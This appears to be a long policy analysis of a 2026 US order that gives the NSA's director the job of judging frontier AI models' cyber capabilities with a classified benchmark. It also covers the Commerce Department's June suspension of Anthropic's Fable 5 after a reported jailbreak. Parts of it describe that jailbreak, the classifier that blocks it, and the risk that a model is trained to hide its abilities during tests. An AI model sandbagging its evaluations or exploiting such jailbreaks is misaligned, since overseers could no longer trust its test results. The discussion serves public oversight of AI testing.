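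Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called it off hours beforehand. Since the previous evening, he had spoken to Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March but still advised him. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Unlike the three men, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

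The draft then leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. It was already voluntary and contained the clause against licensing. Sacks had reportedly argued that companies were cooperating anyway, that any federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. The Next Web reported that the draft also gave CAISI a formal mandate, but the leaked text doesn't mention CAISI.

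The version that Trump signed on 2 June is nearly the same as the draft. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The government's window shrank from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14. The draft also had the builders consult NIST's director directly, while the final text has them consult the commerce secretary "through" that director. The second change may have given Commerce more weight, but it also put a political appointee's department formally ahead of its technical experts.

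Sacks called the shorter window a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had lost overall despite a smaller victory, since practically the same order came out anyway.

The sentence about the NSA's director is identical in the draft and the final order. The late fight over the text changed how long the government could examine a model, but not the NSA's authority. By then the main question between Commerce and the security agencies had been settled, at least on paper, with the NSA deciding and Commerce advising. The final order omitted the proposed new centre under the director of national intelligence.

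Some people hoped for a partnership even after the signing. Budd praised the NSA's expertise in his letter and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and keep publishing research. Gold reported in August that administration officials were still divided. Some wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others thought CAISI was the only agency with the right staff.

### The case for the NSA

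The strongest reason to involve the NSA is its experience in attacking computer systems. A benchmark can record that a model produced a working exploit, but it takes experience to judge whether that exploit would help an attacker or fail against a competent defender. The NSA advertises this as bringing "a hacker mindset to defense". That is a recruiting line, but the skill is real and rare in government.

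The agency also knows what foreign attackers can already do, and the danger from a new model depends on this. Suppose a model can break into a common type of router. If several foreign intelligence services can already do so, the model adds little to their abilities, and the worry is that criminals will gain the same ability. If nobody can do it yet, the model would give everyone a new way to attack. The two cases might call for different thresholds. A developer can measure the model's skill but usually can't tell which case applies.

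Secure facilities and cleared staff matter because the most realistic test tasks use unpatched flaws in important systems, and publishing those tasks would help attackers. Classification also makes it harder for adversaries to work out which exploits the government can and can't detect, as Hickok acknowledges in an otherwise critical essay. And it should reduce contamination, since a developer is unlikely to train on questions that never leave a classified network.

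The NSA has to handle these models in any case. According to The Decoder, General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the agency and Cyber Command (the military's cyber force), has set up a joint task force to put commercial models on top-secret networks. The NSA's AI Security Center will provide most of the technical expertise. Testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks takes many of the same people and machines as checking whether it is safe to install.

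In May, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the bluntest case for involving the NSA, saying it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. But he asked only for access, and in the same remarks he wanted a role for Commerce too. His argument therefore doesn't show that the NSA's director should be the one who decides.

Most of the case for the NSA's role strongly supports having the agency describe the threats, write the hardest tasks and run them. It gives some support for having the NSA advise on the threshold, because a sensible limit depends on what attackers can already do. But the NSA's expertise, like that of developers, doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. It is also an open question, with a long history in encryption, whether an agency that breaks into systems can impartially judge tools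 that help do this.

### One official, two roles

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order makes the NSA's director both the standard-setter and the verifier. It worries mainly about errors, because nobody outside the group has both the expertise and the position to catch them. A benchmark can easily be flawed even when everyone acts in good faith. The tasks might reward a kind of hacking that real attackers rarely use, or the testers might give a model too few attempts. If one agency wrote the standard and another applied it, the second would have reason to question strange results. A director who does both has to notice and admit the mistake without being prompted.

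The separation would also protect companies. With a fixed cut-off and an independent tester, two models with the same score should get the same label. When one official controls both the cut-off and the testing, a developer has only that official's word that its rival was held to the same standard. Developers who set their own thresholds present a similar problem. The NSA has an advantage over them because it doesn't profit from selling the model, but the public can at least read a company's safety framework.

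Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that the director builds the test with Treasury and CISA, with advice from NIST, and must consult two White House officials and the head of CISA before making the determination. Regulators in other fields often write a rule and then apply it, with little controversy. A single decision-maker is also more clearly accountable than a committee, and faster, which matters when the window is 30 days. The label carries no legal penalty, so a mistake should be easy to correct.

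The joint building is the best part of this reply, but the text is ambiguous about whether Treasury and CISA share in setting the threshold. If they do, the objection loses much of its force, because the director would be applying a standard that others had agreed to. The objection is much stronger if the director both sets and applies the threshold.

Consultation is a weaker safeguard. The director has to ask for advice but doesn't have to follow it, record it or give reasons for rejecting it. Everyone the director must consult works for the same president, and some work in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. CISA is the most independent adviser with technical knowledge, but the Brennan Center reported in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The agency had also had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

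The comparison with other regulators can also be used to argue against having the NSA decide. They usually publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Ropes & Gray notes that the NSA's classified criteria will not go through public comment. The stakes are low only as long as officials with stronger powers ignore the label.

The Federation's own proposal is modest: cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and an assessor from a federally funded research centre would be added. The Federation accepts nearly all of the case for the NSA and asks only that someone with a clearance check the work.

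### Who holds each job

This process covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help to design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold no matter how dangerous it was, and the order creates no other category that would cover it. IAPS, a think tank, points out that even for cyber, the order doesn't specify which factors will go into the determination. It might depend on a model's ability to find flaws, its ability to run a whole attack without help, or the cost of using it.

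Under the text of the order, the six jobs fall as follows:

1. Naming the harm: Trump did this only in broad terms, as "advanced cyber capabilities". The three builders have to turn that into something specific.
2. Building the test: Treasury, the NSA and CISA do this together, after consulting NIST and the White House.
3. Setting the cut-off: the NSA's director, on the most natural reading. On the other reading, the three builders set it jointly.
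4. Running the test: the order names no agency. The NSA is the obvious candidate, and its director would probably declare the result.
5. Attaching the consequence: the developer decides whether to share the model and when to release it, under whatever pressure other agencies can bring.
6. Checking the work: nobody outside the government has this job, and the order gives nobody inside it the power to overrule the director's determination except, implicitly, the president.

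## The NSA's classified testing in practice

The executive order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework, and the White House says they met the deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House hasn't published it, and CBS News reported in September that it was still hidden.

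OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so at least three developers know roughly what the government is offering. Other companies may have to decide whether to volunteer without having read the terms.

### What has come out since August

As of early December 2026, no model has been publicly identified as a covered frontier model. The NSA may well have designated one without announcing it, since the order lets officials share assessments "as appropriate" and doesn't require public disclosure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate, because OpenAI placed it at its own highest level for cyber ability in September. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has tested Astra. If it has, and found that the model fell short of the threshold for designation, then either the NSA or OpenAI misjudged the model, or the government sets a higher threshold for cyber ability than OpenAI does.

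The participants are also unknown. Reviewing a draft doesn't commit a company to handing over its models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the NSA had taken a key role in the programme, but that its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not say which companies were taking part. He also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA a model before release, according to ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba*.

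Kosiba did say that the agency was talking to developers to get "access to all the models". He seems to have meant access both for testing and for the NSA's own work, since he linked the talks to the voluntary testing scheme but also spoke of acquiring better technology faster. According to Axios' sources, cited in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026), the NSA was already using Claude Mythos Preview in April. So a deal that gives the agency a model is weak evidence that it is testing the model against the threshold.

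The programme doesn't cover all models either. In August the White House told leading developers that it would exclude models with publicly available weights, which anyone can download and alter. The NSA can test these models after release, like anyone else, but testing before release is more useful for them than for other models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have copied, and users can strip out the safeguards.

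The most informative release of the autumn came from outside the framework. AI developers had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint statement about them (summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the statement did not name the affected systems.

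The NSA's own release sounded more worried. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. It told agencies that run national-security systems to isolate and monitor anything they couldn't fix immediately. The two statements are compatible if the danger is small now but will grow before everyone has upgraded. Still, a bank reading both would struggle to judge how urgently to act, and it couldn't check the agencies' reasoning.

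This episode is a mildly encouraging sign of cooperation, since developers brought dangerous findings to the government and officials acted on them. It is not evidence that the classified benchmark works, because the companies made the discoveries themselves and nothing public connects those discoveries to an NSA test.

### What the testing costs

The Washington Sun reported in September that the NSA is spending billions of dollars on testing AI models in 2026, mostly for computing. The report relies on unnamed sources, and there is no known public confirmation of the figure. If it is right, the NSA is spending at least 200 times CAISI's $10 million annual budget.

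A related request makes spending on this scale easier to believe. In May the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a confidential $9 billion request for advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*. A shortage of chips was limiting the agencies' ability to test or use the latest models on classified networks. But the request covered several agencies and was for using models as well as testing them, and Congress still had to approve the money. The Washington Sun's figure might include some of the same hardware, in which case it would cover more than testing.

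Computing is expensive here partly because a serious test needs many attempts. On the invented benchmark of 20 tasks with a cut-off of 15, suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving any given task on each independent attempt. With 20 attempts per task, it would solve about 13 tasks on average and miss the cut-off. With 40 attempts, which would double the computing cost, it would solve about 17 and become a covered model, even though it is equally dangerous in both cases.

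Secrecy makes testing more expensive. The NSA could access a model through the company's hosted service or run it in a government-controlled environment. The hosted service is cheaper, but it sends the secret tasks through the company's computers. Running the model on a classified network protects the tasks, but the government then needs its own chips and enough electricity and liquid cooling to run them. The developer must also hand over a working copy of its most valuable product.

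According to the New York Times, even if Congress had approved funding immediately, the agencies would have waited a long time for Amazon Web Services and other suppliers to build suitable classified facilities. Mythos could run on older chips, though it worked better on new ones. The government has at most 30 days with a model, so a slow set-up leaves less time for testing. If the testers run out of time after 20 attempts per task, a low score may reflect their hardware.

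### The reasons for a secret benchmark

Classification keeps the tasks out of training data, which guards against contamination. This is a good reason to keep the tasks private but a poor one to classify the whole process, since private tasks are enough and civilian bodies can keep them too. For example, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST announced a platform in July that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

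A second reason for secrecy is to hide what the government can detect. If the benchmark covers ten ways of breaking into a power grid's control systems, an adversary who reads it learns which ten the government is watching for and can look for an eleventh. Keeping the cut-off secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model so that it scores just below it. But the order lets developers ask whether a model in development would count as covered, so a company that asks about several versions will learn roughly where the cut-off is.

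The third and strongest reason is that the NSA can test a model against real weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, including ones that only the NSA knows about. Publishing such tasks would show attackers how to exploit those weaknesses. No civilian body could run this test without access to classified information. The drawback is that defenders can't fix a flaw while the government keeps it secret for use in a test, and the flaws that most need secrecy are also the ones that urgently need patching.

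### What secrecy makes harder

Nobody outside the cleared group can rerun the classified benchmark to see whether they get the same score, or check whether its tasks reward the wrong skill.

Even if the NSA released a model's score, the score alone would leave out a lot. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake along the way. In a hacking test with 20 tasks, two models might both score 14, but one could not start the six tasks it failed, while the other completed all but the last step of each. The second might need only a little help from a human criminal. Seeing the difference requires reading the record of each attempt, which very few people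 can do when the records are classified.

Secrecy can also, as Hickok points out, keep developers' staff who lack security clearances from learning how their own model scored. Suppose the NSA finds that a model is unusually good at attacking hospital systems. The engineers who could add a safeguard need to know this, and so do those who could explain that the score comes from a faulty test. A cleared executive who is allowed to tell them only that "there is a concern" would do little to help them with either task.

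The NNSA avoided this problem with the nuclear classifier by writing its indicators at a level that Anthropic's staff could use. The NSA could similarly describe a dangerous skill to engineers without disclosing the secret flaw that revealed it. But that would take extra work for every finding, and the order doesn't require it.

A secret threshold also forces developers to guess, before any test, whether their models are close to it, whereas they could check for themselves against a public one. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* observes that a company might underestimate its own model and release it, breaking its voluntary commitment without realising. The right to ask in advance should prevent this, but only for a company that already suspects its model is close to the threshold.

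A badly placed threshold is the hardest problem to fix. Dangerous models escape attention if it is too high, while a threshold that is too low makes the government spend its limited time on harmless models and may delay tools that defenders need. People normally discover such errors by comparing verdicts with what happens afterwards. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network next year. If the model had fallen below the threshold, the threshold would need lowering. If the NSA had designated the model and the developer released it anyway, the threshold would have worked and the voluntary arrangement would be the weakness. These failures need different remedies, but the public wouldn't know which one had occurred.

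The NSA can make this comparison itself, probably with better information about attacks than anyone else. But Congress and the public would have to trust the agency to admit a mistake.

### Publishing everything except the tasks

Most of the good reasons for secrecy concern the tasks, so an obvious compromise is to keep the tasks secret and publish the method and results. The UK AISI already publishes results for models it names, and CAISI recently helped produce a chemistry benchmark that takes a similar approach.

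FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the chemistry test, called DualChem. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, built it with CAISI. The test has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Many are ambiguous because the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale kept the data private so that models wouldn't have seen it.

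Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although the researchers had expected them to.

Outsiders can use this information even though they can't see the questions. For example, a chemist could object that answering ambiguous questions correctly is a poor guide to whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent. A developer could ask how experts rated the danger, since the models' own ratings were so different. Nobody could raise these useful objections about the NSA's benchmark.

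The NSA could publish the kinds of systems its tasks cover, the number of attempts it allows, the scoring rule and the verdict on each model. The verdicts would probably tell criminals little new about which models to use or steal, because OpenAI announced Astra's cyber rating itself and developers routinely advertise how well their models do. Detailed scores are a more serious concern because they could reveal the NSA's own secrets. If the agency reported a separate score for attacks on one maker's routers, readers might infer that it knows of unfixed flaws in them. A single overall score would avoid most of this risk.

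Publishing the cut-off is riskier than publishing verdicts, since developers could aim just below it. But if the tasks stay secret, a developer can't measure its score precisely, and weakening a model's hacking skill to escape review might be a good outcome anyway. The greater danger is that a developer trains the model to hide its ability during tests. The NSA would need to guard against that even if the cut-off were secret, because developers would still know that one exists.

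The compromise still leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the tasks are any good. The NSA could reduce this problem by releasing old tasks once developers have fixed the software flaws and users have had time to install the fixes. Researchers could then look for mistakes in the old tasks, and a benchmark with many mistakes would lose credibility. Some tasks would have to stay secret because they use techniques that still work against other systems, and only people with a clearance could check those.

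Other parts of the programme don't need secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital could then find out whether it qualifies for early access to a powerful model, and a rejected company could challenge the decision. Neither would learn anything about the benchmark. The framework could also be public, since the government hasn't classified it.

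### Congress and freedom of information

Hickok, writing for Tech Policy Press, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records.

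The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can ask for classified briefings on the benchmark. But committee members can't publicly repeat what they hear, and most other members of Congress won't hear it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers were already calling the administration's approach to AI "ad-hoc".

Hickok also says that freedom-of-information requests can't obtain the criteria or the results. She is almost certainly right about the benchmark. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records, and a 1959 law separately allows the NSA to withhold information about its activities. The framework is more likely to be released because it is unclassified. Someone could request it from Treasury or CISA, which helped to design it and don't have the NSA's special protection. Those agencies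 could still remove trade secrets and internal advice, and the request might take years. Even a full release would show how the programme works but not where the threshold is set.

Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center, makes a broader criticism. He told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, which he thinks overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. He argues that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Toh was talking about the administration's AI policy in general, but his criticism clearly applies to the secret threshold.

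One privacy safeguard may exist outside the order. Officials told the New York Times in May that a planned contract between Anthropic and the government would bar the NSA from using the company's model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted similar terms with other developers. Such a ban would help with Hickok's worry about surveillance, but it wouldn't help anyone judge the threshold.

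According to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the administration's stated aim is to promote innovation and security by working with private companies. Trump also argues that more regulation would hinder the United States in its competition with China. These are reasons for a voluntary scheme, and protecting the government's knowledge of software flaws is a reason to classify the tasks, but none of them explains why the unclassified framework should stay unpublished.

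### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name follows an order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law permits, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently its renamed AI Security Center.

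In a post quoted by Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump gave the Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its 120-day term would end in mid-February 2027 if it runs from that meeting.

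Clayton has three vice chairs, and each leads a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*:

- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, handles reporting and response. His committee will develop ways for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
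- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, handles critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), handles law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also lead a working group on the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that Trump and several AI companies signed in September.

None of this gives the Force the power to stop a release or compel a test. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing under their existing powers. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the department has set up its own task force to coordinate its AI cases and work with Clayton's group. But releasing a covered model isn't an offence under the order, so a prosecutor would need some other violation. The Force discussed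 no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Democrats have criticised the Force on similar grounds. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

The Force's announced tasks don't include setting or applying the cyber threshold, so the NSA's director still makes that decision. Clayton has only indirect influence over it. He heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, but the agency is part of the Defense Department and its director answers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who is also a member of the Force. Cairncross already had a right to be consulted about the threshold. He now shares the work on the accord with Clayton, which gives both men regular contact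 with the developers whose models the NSA wants to test.

Before the June order, Cairncross's office had wanted a large testing centre under the director of national intelligence, but Trump left it out of the order. The Force still gives the director a leading role in AI policy, but without the testing centre. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, so it does little to restore the influence Commerce lost in the spring.

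The Force's report could matter more than its powers. Under its charter, the Force is reportedly meant to report on standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also mentions a possible legal duty to report security breaches. The Force plans to study biosecurity and the control of models as well as hacking, so it could recommend thresholds for dangers that the June order does not cover. But David Sacks, who will lead the risk study, argued in May that even a voluntary federal review could slow companies down, so he seems unlikely to recommend a stricter one.

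Trump could act on the report without waiting for Congress. The NSA director's authority over the threshold comes from an executive order, and the president can transfer that authority to someone else by signing another.

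## The June 2026 order to Anthropic to suspend a model

The Super Intelligence Force can't stop a release, but the Commerce Department had already stopped one in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

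The Congressional Research Service was almost certainly referring to this order when it wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It didn't name the model, but no other known suspension fits the description. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

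Lutnick's order restricted only foreigners' access, and Anthropic complied by suspending the model entirely. According to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban meant the model couldn't be out. Lutnick replied, "That's the point," so he may have intended the full suspension.

### How the order came about

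The immediate cause of the order was a jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

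Accounts conflict about what happened before the order. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts could be true if different offices told Anthropic different things.

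The NSA may also have played a part. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then told them about roughly 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post's story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

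### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited. One is a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

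The regulation fit the order poorly because it concerns specific countries, while the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. A more serious problem is that access to a model may not count as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. People who use Fable over the internet see its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

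Commerce's best reply is that foreign users could copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. This is a real risk, and Anthropic has warned about it. But the rules on releases to foreigners don't cover finished programs, even though people can reconstruct source code from them with enough effort. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

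These doubts were little immediate help to Anthropic. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026), and the company complied within hours.

### The evidence and the missing threshold

Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence might use the models but gave no facts to support this. None of the published accounts of his letter mentions a test score or a threshold. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.

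Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done after the jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though Amazon and the government have seen the original report and could dispute it. Officials might also have feared that a trick that worked on routine requests would later work on dangerous ones.

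The nearest thing to a threshold came from an unnamed official. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports the official's claim that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This makes one company's product the cut-off, with no published way to tell whether another model has reached it.

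In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It isn't publicly known whether CAISI assessed Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter or, if it did, what it concluded.

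In June, two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked who evaluated the model, whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In his reported testimony, Kessler left these questions largely unanswered, but he confirmed that the suspension letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. Lutnick signed the suspension letter, but the public record doesn't show whether he, Bessent or the White House made the decision.

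### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

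The published fixes don't address the legal reason for the order. The classifier blocks one technique for every user, whereas Lutnick's stated concern was who the users were. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address foreign access.

### A licence alongside a voluntary scheme

Lutnick required one company to get a licence just ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer didn't apply because it covers only the order's section on model testing, and Lutnick relied on export law.

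Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary pathway in Trump's order. But volunteering hadn't protected Anthropic, which already had a testing partnership with CAISI and says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Other developers could reasonably question the value of a favourable government test if another office can override it within days.

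Lutnick's order also complicates the case for civilian control. It was the most forceful US action against a released model, and it came from a civilian department that acted in private and had no published standard. Moving responsibility for the threshold from the NSA to Commerce wouldn't by itself make decisions more open or less political.

### The NSA as customer and examiner

The suspension cut off some of the government's own access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. A US official said NSA red teams had also lost Mythos because they used it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders.

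Those teams had apparently found it very useful. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The same official said Warner had misunderstood, and the work was an exercise to test internal networks. Even the milder account suggests the agency had good reasons to want the model.

In the June episode, the NSA reportedly pushed for controls on a company whose model it was using. This is some evidence against the concern that an agency may be tempted to judge a model leniently if it wants to use it, though the NSA may not have expected to lose its own access.

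A customer can also be too harsh, especially during a contract dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) recounts that Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported in April that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview while the department argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

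Anthropic is suing Hegseth, and the NSA's director reports to him, so Anthropic would have to accept a secret verdict on its next model from its opponent's subordinate. There is no public evidence that the NSA has ever manipulated a test to help or punish a developer. But Anthropic would have good reason to doubt an unfavourable result, and classification would keep the NSA from showing the public that it had been fair. This is a strong reason for someone outside the Defense Department to check the work, even if the NSA runs the tests.

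### The supply-chain cases

The Defense Department used two statutes against Anthropic, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. The results so far are split.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in California in August that the government couldn't impose sweeping penalties based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the government's views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

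On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that the law concerns Anthropic's actions, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

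The Defense Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work, but other federal agencies can use it. After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Axios had expected the government to appeal Lin's decision.

The judges' disagreement shows the danger of vague thresholds. Two of the three accepted that "supply-chain risk" could cover limits a company had openly announced, though many people would take the term to mean hidden sabotage.

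### Whether Commerce singled Anthropic out

Lutnick's order may have been part of the same feud, since no other developer is known to have received such a letter and several administration officials had attacked Anthropic in public. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

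The order also has innocent explanations. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers in the same month, so it was worried about more than one company. OpenAI agreed, while David Sacks, the White House adviser, says Amodei refused to fix Fable's jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks also denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. And Anthropic had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, which some officials understandably believed.

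The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out favouritism. With a published standard, Anthropic could have asked why GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, was still on sale, and Commerce would have had to explain the difference in treatment.

### Acting on secret evidence

The best defence of Lutnick's order is that a real emergency might look much like this to outsiders. According to Nolan, Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Amazon jailbreak. If officials had learned this from an intercepted message, telling Anthropic how they knew might have exposed the source, and waiting for a full evaluation would have given the group more time. Cutting off access that evening could then have been the right choice, even if the government could publish none of its evidence.

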